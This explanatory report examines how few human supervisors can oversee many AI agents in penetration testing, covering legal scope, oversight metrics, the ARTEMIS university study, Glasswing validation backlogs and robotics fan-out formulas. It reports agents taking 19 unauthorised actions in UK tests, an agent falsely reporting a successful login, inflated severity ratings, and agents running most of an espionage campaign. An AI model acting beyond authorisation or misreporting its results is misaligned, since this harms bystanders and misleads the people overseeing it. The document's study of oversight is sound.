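# Small human teams supervising many AI agents in penetration testing and other adversarial work

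## What does it mean for a few people to supervise many agents?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. For decades, small teams of specialists did this work largely by hand, using scanning tools to speed up the routine parts. AI agents now do much of it. One person can start several agents, or several hundred, and each will probe a target, try out attacks and write up the results. That person becomes a supervisor who sets the agents' tasks, watches them, approves or stops their actions and answers for the outcome. It is unclear how many agents one person can supervise in this way. The question matters more in security than in most office work, because an agent's mistake can mean breaking into a computer whose owner never agreed to the test.

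### Agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, without a person choosing each step. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A conventional vulnerability scanner runs checks that a programmer wrote beforehand, and anyone can read them to learn what it will do. An agent gets an instruction in plain language, such as to find a route from the public website to the customer database, and then works out its own course of action. According to Foster, agents persist over time and accumulate context, decide for themselves when to act, work towards goals that are often vague or in conflict, and operate in open environments whose relevant features nobody could list in advance. Each of these four properties has precedents in older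 software, but their combination in one general-purpose system is new, and it means that a supervisor who knows an agent's instructions still does not know what it will do.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system made up of a model, a "harness" (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, credentials and approval gates), an environment, and a person or institution that delegates authority. These parts vary independently, so a weak model with an administrator's password can do more damage than a strong one with no network connection. Separating them also helps in interpreting the time horizon, a popular measure of progress defined as the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Zhu and Cai note that it measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system can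 safely be left alone.

### The penetration test and its scope

The US standards agency NIST, in its 2008 guide to security testing, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, though it accepts other divisions. During planning, the client and the testers agree on goals and rules, management signs them, and no testing takes place. In the discovery phase, the testers collect network addresses, employee names and software versions, and compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit suspected vulnerabilities to confirm that they are real. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, so the testers return to discovery from there and look for new things to attack. Repeating these two phases can lead them to targets that nobody anticipated during planning. Throughout the test, the testers keep logs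 and give periodic updates, and at the end they write a report that describes the vulnerabilities, rates their risk and recommends fixes.

The scope is the set of systems that the client has authorised the testers to test and the methods they may use. NIST advises listing the authorised systems by address, along with any systems that are off limits (such as a payroll database too important to risk) and any prohibited activities, in terms that leave no room for interpretation. A client can give permission only for what it controls. If part of its network runs on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too, as do organisations that share a server with the client. NIST also tells testers to check, before they start, that every public address on the list belongs to the client.

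These precautions exist because testing is dangerous even when it goes to plan. Real attacks on working systems can knock them out, and according to NIST, experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Testing can also affect outsiders, as when a scan for wireless devices reaches those of the firm next door. British practice deals with the danger partly by making one person answerable. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires each test to have a named team leader who is responsible for the behaviour, actions and advice of the whole team, and whom the client and the testers must be able to reach throughout. The rules on team composition don't limit how many testers one leader may have, which hardly mattered when a company had to find and hire each tester.

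Permission also separates a test from a crime. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by using a computer with intent to gain access to programs or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer's operation or are reckless about doing so. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a similar structure. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show access without authorisation, or beyond it, and must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that put the access outside their authorisation.

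A human tester who knowingly steps outside the scope is therefore legally exposed. These laws are hard to apply to agents because they depend on what a person knew, and the person may have known nothing. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the US Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the existing statute for intrusions that no human directed. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagreed, at least about repeat cases, saying that after the second or third such incident a company can hardly claim that it did not know its agents could do this. In the summer of 2026, a US appeals court held in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the statute. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) remarks that the difficulty is working out which person. Two US senators have since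 introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The pressure for it is understandable, since UK researchers reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during cyber tests involving real external systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*).

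Penetration testing is closely related to red teaming and incident response. A red team plays the part of an adversary against an organisation, sometimes targeting its buildings and staff as well. In incident response, the defensive counterpart, responders find an intruder, contain the damage and restore the systems. All three are adversarial professional work, in which a real or simulated attacker tries to get past a defender. All three also depend on permission that outsiders cannot see. In 2019, police arrested Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn inside an Iowa courthouse during a red-team assignment for the state's judicial branch. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributes the incident to miscommunication between the judicial branch and local law enforcement. The burglary charges were dropped within months, but the dispute lasted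 until January 2026, when the defendants agreed to pay the two men $600,000, according to Diaz's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). In their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), De Mercurio and Wynn insist that their work "was authorized, professional, and performed in the public interest".

The same ambiguity exists on a network, and it makes supervision harder than in most jobs because a serious error can look like success. The same command can be authorized testing at one address and an intrusion at the next, and the two log entries may differ by a single digit. NIST asks testers to plan for the case in which the client's responders detect an attack during a test and cannot tell whether it comes from the testers or from a real adversary.

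### Four acts of supervision

People often describe supervision as having "a human in the loop", a phrase that covers several different activities. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes steering before an agent runs, monitoring while it runs and auditing afterwards. It counts approval requests as part of monitoring. With many agents, it makes sense to treat handling these requests as a fourth activity, because a request comes to the supervisor, while watching requires the supervisor to notice something that nobody has flagged.

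Setting limits beforehand means fixing the scope, credentials, permitted tools and budget. This takes about the same work for a hundred agents as for one, but a wrong address in the scope affects all hundred. Approving single actions means that an agent pauses before a consequential step, such as running an exploit, and waits for a yes or no. More agents make more requests, and each request arrives with little of the history that would explain it. Watching live gives the supervisor a chance to catch problems that no rule anticipated, but the supervisor has to keep up with the agents. NIST suggests daily reports during the active phase of a month-long test, which suits human testers but gives an agent a very long time to go wrong between reports.

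Reviewing the agents' work afterwards removes the time pressure, but by then any harm has been done. Reading the record can also take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them all.

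A person can take part in all four acts and still catch very little. In an invented example, a tester copies the client's address list into the agent's limits, unaware that one address now belongs to another customer of the same hosting company. The agent asks to run an exploit there, and the tester approves because the command looks sensible and the address is on the list. The live log then shows a successful login, as it would in a good test, and the final report describes a confirmed vulnerability. The tester has followed the procedure, but none of the four checks has revealed that the agent broke into another customer's server.

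Something similar, though harmless, happened in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed. Researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The results fell within the expected range, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have accepted them. The team discovered only by tracing the steps that the agent had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

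Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, and controlling what it may do. Builders tend to provide buttons for intervening but neglect these conditions, because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of an agent's work. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that the availability of a takeover button does not prove that anyone is in effective control. Without that knowledge, observation and control, a supervisor risks becoming what Passi and Singh, borrowing an established term, call a "moral crumple zone", a person better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

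### Counting what gets past

A supervisor's presence proves little, so supervision needs its own measure. Oversight quality is how often a supervisor catches a harmful or wrong action, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. The detection rate is the share of an agent's real errors or harmful actions that the supervisor notices. It is inadequate on its own, because a supervisor who halted every agent every minute would miss nothing but would also prevent any testing. Oversight quality therefore also counts false alarms, when the supervisor stops an action that was fine. Delay matters because a supervisor who notices only after an agent has copied a stranger's files is too late to prevent it. Even a supervisor who notices a problem may fail to stop it, because the agent may have finished or the control may not work.

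Throughput is the number of systems tested, vulnerabilities reported or hours of agent work completed, and it usually rises as a supervisor adds agents. It is also much easier to see than the failures a supervisor misses, because the vulnerabilities that agents find go into the report, while a missed failure goes unrecorded unless the victim reports it.

A simple formula connects the number of agents with the failures that get past. Let n be the number of agents under one supervisor, p the chance that any one of them fails seriously during a shift, and d(n) the detection rate when the supervisor has n agents to look after. The expected number of missed failures per shift is then

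n × p × (1 − d(n)).

The following figures are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose p is 0.02, so each agent has a one in fifty chance of a serious failure per shift. A supervisor notices 90 per cent of failures with three agents and 60 per cent with twelve. In the middle row, four supervisors share the twelve agents, for comparison.

| Invented arrangement | Detection rate | Failures expected per shift | Caught | Missed |
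|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, 3 agents | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| Four supervisors, 3 agents each | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| One supervisor, 12 agents | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.144 | 0.096 |

Quadrupling the number of agents increases misses sixteenfold, from one every 167 shifts to roughly one every ten. Thin supervision explains only part of this increase. Twelve agents do four times as much work, so they would produce four times the misses even if the supervisor's detection rate stayed the same. The remaining factor of four comes from spreading one person's attention. To keep misses at the original 0.006 per shift, the supervisor of twelve agents would have to notice 97.5 per cent of failures, a higher rate than before, although the job is harder. An employer who sees only the "caught" column will think the overstretched supervisor has become more vigilant, because the supervisor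 catches nearly three times as many failures as before.

The formula assumes at most one serious failure per agent per shift and the same p for every agent. Copies of one model that share a faulty scope list will tend to fail together. This doesn't change the average number of misses, but it clusters them, so a dozen may come at once after a long period with none. Agents that cooperate can also fail in ways that single agents cannot, for instance by passing on incomplete information, and then p rises with n. The formula also assumes that the supervisor stops every failure they notice. If they stop only half of those, harmful failures in the three-agent case rise from 0.006 to 0.033 per shift.

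The larger uncertainty is in d(n). An organisation chooses n and can estimate p by running its agents in a sealed copy of a network, but no published study appears to have measured how detection changes with the number of agents in live penetration testing. The detection rate might hold steady up to the fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work, and then collapse. It might also fall from the second agent onwards, or stay high with many agents if good alerts direct the supervisor's attention to the right place. It may depend on p too, because of automation complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Passi and Singh expect highly reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones for this reason. A team that assumes detection is holding steady when it is steadily declining will add agents for months and see its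 throughput rise, and none of the figures it sees will reveal the problem.

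## How do security teams use many agents today?

Security teams tend to have people plan a penetration test and review its results, while agents do the testing in between. Synack, which sells penetration testing, describes the usual order of work. People first define the authorised systems, the goals, the exclusions, the credentials and the conditions under which testing must stop. The AI system then maps the hosts, services and accounts inside those limits, forms hypotheses about weak points and tests them. Afterwards, people review the evidence.

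Adding agents adds little to the work of setting limits, but someone has to check every finding the agents report. Whether agents save time overall therefore depends on what they report, and a test on a working university network produced unusually detailed evidence about that.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared ten security professionals with several AI systems on the computer science networks of a large research university. The test covered 12 subnets (separately addressed parts of a network) with about 8,000 hosts. Participants started with a student's access rights. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

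In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, a lead agent, which Lin and colleagues call the supervisor, keeps a task list and notes and starts sub-agents with instructions written for one task each. When a scan turns up something promising, the lead agent sends a sub-agent to probe it in the background and continues its own work. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once, with an average of 2.82. Before ARTEMIS reports a finding, a triage module checks its quality and whether it is in scope, tries to reproduce it, and rates its severity.

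The researchers ran two versions. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other shared the lead role among five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3 Pro) and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten. They also tested existing systems, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a research agent called CyAgent. Participants earned points for each vulnerability based on how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do.

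| Rank of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. That result drew most of the interest, but the rate of false findings matters more for supervisors. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which two were false. The two ARTEMIS runs submitted 22, of which seven were false, even after the triage module had filtered them. A reviewer used to human colleagues would see false reports rise from about one in 35 to nearly one in three.

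In one of these errors, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with default passwords because the server had returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. The login had failed, and the code meant only that the server had delivered the login page again. A person using a browser would have seen this at once, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line and could barely use graphical interfaces.

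Working from the command line sometimes helped ARTEMIS. Modern browsers refused to load an old server-management console because its encryption was outdated, and no professional broke into it. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in by setting their command-line tool to ignore the problem. Parallel work helped too. One professional noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have sent a sub-agent straight away. But eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a remote-control tool, while ARTEMIS reported only minor misconfigurations in it and moved on.

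Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising where a weakness might be than exploiting it. If so, an experienced tester who says "look harder at that machine" may add more than one who only approves and rejects. But to give such advice, a tester has to follow what an agent is doing, and can't do that for very many agents at once.

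The abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional on an average US salary. But the $18 version came seventh, and five of its 11 findings were false. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the charges for using the models, not the cost of the people who kept the test safe. A member of the research team watched each agent session and could kill the process, shut down the machine or cut its connection, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network.

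A rough calculation suggests why that omission matters. If a $60-an-hour professional watches one run of the cheap version, the total cost is $78 an hour, more than paying the professional to do the test alone. If the professional watches four runs, the cost per run falls to $33 an hour. (The watchers in the study were trained computer science students, who presumably cost less.) Most of the saving therefore comes from having each person watch more runs, which gives a company that buys agents to save money a reason to do so.

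The study has several limits, which the paper lists. Ten hours is short, since most tests last a week or two. The IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people and a handful of runs are too few for firm statistics. The ranking also depends on the scoring. Another professional also had 13 valid findings, with the highest severity score, but came fourth because those flaws were easier to find and exploit.

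The models also all date from 2025, and newer ones do much better. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which has exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on that programme, includes early results from outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. The internet company Cloudflare used it to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Neither result repeats the university experiment, because a simulated network has no bystanders and Cloudflare was examining software it owns. Still, these results suggest that the ARTEMIS ranking is a low estimate of what agents can find now.

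### Where agents lose track

In penetration tests, agents do worst at moving from one stage to the next. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a systematic review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. The researchers divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access after a break-in), and looked at what agents need to get through all of them.

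Agents can often manage a single stage of an attack, but between stages they lose track of which machine they are on, whose password they hold, which sessions are still open, which routes still work and what they have permission to do. PentestEval, a benchmark cited in the review, put success over a whole attack at 31 per cent. Compounding failure rates would account for some of this, since an agent that got through each of seven stages 85 per cent of the time would complete all seven only 32 per cent of the time. But the review also points to errors that carry forward. Agents keep working from outdated information, or file it under the wrong machine or account. They accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did with its login, and pass the mistake on to other agents.

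These problems may not show up in laboratory tests. Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best competing system did so in three. Lin and colleagues also tried Incalmo on the university network, where it stalled in early reconnaissance and found nothing. They blame the stall on its rigid plan of tasks.

Confusion of this kind is hard to supervise because each command can look sensible by itself. Suppose an agent finds a password on one server and tries it on another. A supervisor reviewing the request has to know where the password came from and whether the client's permission covers its use on the second machine, but the agent may no longer have that information. The reviewers therefore want every credential's source, owner, permitted target, expiry date and authorised testing method recorded before an agent tries it. They also think that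 the model that takes an action shouldn't be the one that judges whether it worked.

Teams also have to clean up after their agents, which is easy to forget when the findings look good. Agents change things such as files, services, permissions and scheduled tasks as they work, and the reviewers want testing systems to undo all of these changes and measure how well the clean-up went. A tester working alone might remember adding an account to a server, but someone supervising twenty agents has no such memory, so the agents' own records have to be right.

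### The queue of findings to check

Security teams have to confirm that each reported vulnerability is real, that it matters and that nobody has reported it before. This work, called validation or triage, takes time even when the agents do well. If agents deliver 200 findings, 18 per cent of them false (the rate in the better ARTEMIS run), and each takes 20 minutes to check, the team spends about 67 hours checking, including 12 hours on the 36 false findings. It can't skip the false findings because it has to check them to know they are false.

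If better agents cut the share of false findings from 18 to 6 per cent, the time wasted on them would drop from 12 hours to four. Checking all 200 findings would still take 67 hours, because the total depends on how many findings arrive. Eighteen runs like the better ARTEMIS one would produce about 200 findings in ten hours. One person could check 30 in that time, which is less than the output of three runs. Copies of one system would find many of the same things, so the real load might be lighter, though spotting duplicates also takes work.

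This problem is far larger in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with partners. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet runs on. By May 2026 the company was writing that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities, rather than on how fast anyone could find them. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities from its open-source work. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers, the often volunteer developers who look after each project, had patched 629.

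That leaves about 31,600 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. At 20 minutes each, they would take one person nearly six working years, and 20 minutes is probably far too little, since the firms reproduce each bug, judge its severity and write a report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying on 8 October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic then had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. If the October and November figures count the same things, the total number of candidates grew by almost 9,000 in under four weeks, while the number reviewed grew by a few hundred.

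One response is to send reports out unchecked. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November, 3,225 had gone out without an independent review. Some maintainers had asked for this. It gets the information out sooner, but moves the checking from paid specialists to maintainers who may be doing it in their spare time. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down, because a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

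Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, gives an idea of the burden. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, Poireault writes, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by a security company, lists the other nine as still awaiting assessment. About three-quarters of the reports with a verdict were therefore wrong. Curl also had trouble with AI-written reports from other senders. Its developers shut down their bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities, because poor submissions were putting a "high load" on the security team, according to Woollacott's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*.

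Three-quarters of the reports to curl were wrong, while the outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of findings, and VulnCheck takes this contrast as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure. But curl is only one project, no outside firm had reviewed its reports, and the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. A maintainer applies the stricter test of whether the bug is a vulnerability in that particular project. A team that buys an agent because of its "true positive rate" should check which test the rate is based on.

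VulnCheck's other criticisms vary in strength. It is right that duplicates have piled up. The number in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. The longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report or fix the same bug, so part of the reviewers' work loses its value. VulnCheck's figure of 217 fixes is less solid, because it counts only ledger entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's total of patched findings is 629. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the critique with Anthropic's data and concluded that it is partly right but also relies on a reading that the data don't support. He also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. These counts omit bugs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, and a company that repairs its own code presumably has a shorter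 queue.

### What a machine can prove and what it can't

Teams can shorten the queue by automating more of the checking, which works well for some vulnerabilities. If an agent reports that a certain file makes a program overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, a script can run the program on that file and check whether it crashes. If an agent reports that it can read protected files on a server, the testers can place a long random string in such a file beforehand and ask the agent for it. The agent can't guess the string, so a correct answer confirms the report, and nobody has to read the agent's explanation.

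Microsoft's vulnerability-hunting system, MDASH, uses a series of specialised agents that separately scan code, debate suspected flaws, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit what remains, to find out whether an attacker could use a flaw in practice (InfoQ, 2026). Microsoft reports that MDASH found 96 per cent of the known past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. These figures measure recall, the share of real flaws that a search finds, and do not measure how many wrong reports the system also produced. A later pilot gives some indication of that number. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, fewer than one in twenty raw findings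 became a report that a maintainer had to read.

An automatic proof is reliable only if it checks for the right effect. ARTEMIS had a module that tried to reproduce its findings, but repeating the failed login would have produced the same "200 OK". A sound test would have requested a page that only a logged-in user can see. Someone has to devise such a test for each kind of vulnerability before the agents start.

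Other findings have no decisive effect to look for. The standard example is a flaw in business logic, where the software works as its programmers designed it but the design itself is wrong. For example, an online shop might refund the full price of an item bought at half price with a voucher. An agent can reproduce the refund repeatedly, but whether it is a serious flaw or intended depends on the shop's policy. That policy may not exist in writing, so a tester may have to ask the client.

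Severity ratings need similar judgement. In the first weeks of Glasswing, reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real vulnerabilities but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, thinks a better prompt from an expert in severity ratings might close some of this gap. For now, a person who sorts the queue by the agent's own ratings will find nearly all the findings rated high or critical.

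A reproducible effect also doesn't show that the testers had permission to cause it. If the scope lists a wrong address, as in the earlier example of the shared hosting company, they can have flawless proof of an exploit against a system they had no right to attack.

Automation therefore changes what people check as well as how much. If scripts settle 150 of the 200 findings in the earlier example, and the other 50 need a conversation with the client and take an hour each, people still spend 50 hours on them, down from 67 for all 200. The remaining work is harder, and the tester no longer has the easy cases to learn from. SRLabs, a security consultancy, says that verification in audits depends on people, and that when findings arrive faster than people can verify them, teams start working to close items instead of reducing risk.

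### How autonomous is "autonomous"?

Builders of these systems often call them autonomous, but the word usually applies only to the middle of the job. Lin and colleagues present ARTEMIS as fully autonomous, and no tester chose its targets or wrote its exploits during a run. But people wrote the scope, watched every session, let flagged traffic through and worked with the IT department to sort and patch what it found. Synack, which has an interest in stressing human expertise, advises buyers to disregard the label and ask which tasks the system performs, what evidence it produces and where a qualified person remains responsible.

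All ten professionals in the university test ran automated scanners and then checked the output themselves. The strongest balanced scanning with manual checking, while the weaker ones missed opportunities because they trusted the tools too much. Human-led testing already involved supervising machines before agents arrived, but a supervisor of agents has to judge their decisions as well as their output.

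Criminals and spies have delegated the most work to agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in one operation, and estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. These figures give some idea of how little human input an attack needs to work, but they are a poor guide to how much a lawful test needs, because a spy has no client to answer to and no reason to care whose server breaks.

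Synack, Lin and colleagues, Anthropic and Microsoft do not report how many agents each tester supervises in ordinary practice. The closest figure comes from the university, where a person watched each session and a session could run eight sub-agents at once. No agent left the scope or did anything unsafe, so the watchers had no serious failure to catch, and their detection rate is unknown even at that ratio.

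## How many agents can one person keep up with?

Robotics researchers found a formula for how many machines one person can run, about two decades before security teams had much reason to ask. It is easy to apply to a penetration test by hand, but it has done less well at predicting what happens when people face several robots at once. The reasons matter to anyone who would use it to staff a team of testers.

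### The fan-out formula

A robot left alone works well for a while and then gets worse, because it reaches an obstacle or the end of its instructions. Olsen and Goodrich built their model on this pattern in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to acceptable work. These two times determine the fan-out, which is the number of robots one operator can keep usefully at work.

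Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the operator for IT of that. It therefore takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time. If the share is one fifth, the operator can run five robots, so fan-out is one divided by the share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

The 1 is the robot the operator is dealing with, and NT / IT is the number of robots working alone in the meantime.

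Suppose an agent can probe a group of servers for 20 minutes before it runs out of useful things to try, and a tester needs five minutes to read what it did and give it new directions. The fan-out is 20 / 5 + 1 = 5. The tester goes round five agents in 25 minutes and returns to the first just as it needs new directions. This schedule has no slack, so if two agents stop at the same moment, one has to wait.

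### Waiting and checking

Cummings and colleagues added waiting time (WT) to the formula, in a version that Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, set out and tested:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A robot may wait while the operator helps another robot, during an exchange with the operator, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Nothing limits how long the last kind of wait can be. If the tester in the example takes five minutes on average to notice a stopped agent, fan-out falls from 5 to 3. The extended formula is more a rough penalty than a derivation, because it counts an agent's idle minutes as minutes of the supervisor's work, even though the supervisor may well be directing another agent at the time.

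In penetration testing, somebody also has to check what the agents report, and the formula wasn't written with that work in mind. If checking takes ten minutes per run, the supervisor spends 15 minutes on each agent instead of five, and fan-out drops to 20 / 15 + 1, or about 2.3. The table shows this and other invented cases, with times in minutes.

| Case | Working alone | Directing | Checking | Waiting | Fan-out |
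|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Direction, slow to notice | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Direction and checking | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Direction and checking, slow to notice | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Two-hour runs with checking | 120 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 2.8 |

Checking reduces output even more than it reduces fan-out. If no agent has to wait its turn, NT / IT is also the hours of unattended work that a supervisor gets for each hour of their own, and checking lowers it from 4 to 1.3. Letting the agent carry on with its next task during the check doesn't raise this figure. The agents stand idle less, but the supervisor can keep only about 1.7 of them going, so the output per hour of the supervisor's time is the same.

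Longer runs raise fan-out only modestly because they also produce more to check. In the last row, the agent works alone for six times as long and produces six times as much to check. If checking takes half as long as the run, fan-out stays below 3 however long the agent runs. Faster checking helps far more. If scripts like those that read a planted string cut the hour of checking to 12 minutes, fan-out in the last row would rise from 2.8 to about 8.

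A longer neglect time also doesn't necessarily mean a better robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can increase it by making the robot slower, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than it saves.

### Why interaction time grows

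The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expected it to rise with the number of robots. They divided it into choosing which robot to help, getting up to date on its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. Planning time depends mostly on the task, but choosing and getting up to date take longer when there are more robots to choose from and more situations to keep in mind.

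Robotics researchers suspect that the need to catch up on what each robot has been doing limits fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, more than anything else, whatever the robots can do. In a penetration test, a tester who returns to an agent after 20 minutes can't simply ask it where things stand, because agents tend to lose track of that themselves.

Software can choose which agent a supervisor looks at next, but it may overlook one that needs attention. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a guard watching security cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, a quick intruder may slip past while the guard is looking at another picture. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, the guard will see mostly waving trees on a windy night. Similarly, a system that ranked security agents by lack of progress would keep showing the supervisor an agent stuck on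 a dead server, while one that had moved smoothly on to a third party's network stayed at the bottom of the list.

False alarms also take up time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the basic model leaves out false alarms and assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches from one robot to the next in sequence.

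### Robots in a maze

Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas on twelve people, most of them students, who each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on camera. When time ran out, the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

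Teams of six and eight robots brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, although they tended to reach objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots. The best results came with four to six robots.

None of the formulas predicted this range consistently. The original formula gave a higher fan-out when it used measurements from operators with more robots. As the number of robots increased, interaction time barely changed, but neglect time grew a great deal. This was partly because operators with more robots sent them on longer trips, and partly because people with eight robots left each one alone until it reached its goal, while people with two kept interfering.

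The fan-out formula is partly circular because neglect time can depend on how busy the testers already are. Suppose a security company times how long its testers leave their agents alone, and the testers are already overstretched. It will record long neglect times, calculate a high fan-out and conclude that its testers can supervise more agents. To avoid this, it would have to measure how long an agent's work stays acceptable, which requires somebody to inspect the work.

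Adding waiting time made the predictions steadier but too low. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that also accounts for how well the robots perform. This method predicted a best team size of three from most of the measurements and five from the rest, and its predictions were the closest on average.

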